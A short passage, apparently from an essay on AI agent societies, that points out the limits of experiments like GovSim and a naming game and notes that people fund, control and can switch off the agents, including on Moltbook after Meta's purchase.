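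The experiments were also short. A run of GovSim covered at most 12 simulated months, and the naming game needed only a few dozen rounds. Human institutions have to survive the death of their founders and the arrival of members who never agreed to the rules. Remembering only the last five games keeps an agent from holding a long grudge, but also from knowing who kept a promise last year.

People also provide and pay for the electricity and computers, and decide when to switch the agents off. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, so a company now controls its rules and could close it. The agents on the site have never had to divide a limited supply of power among themselves, and none would have lost power if they had all quarrelled.
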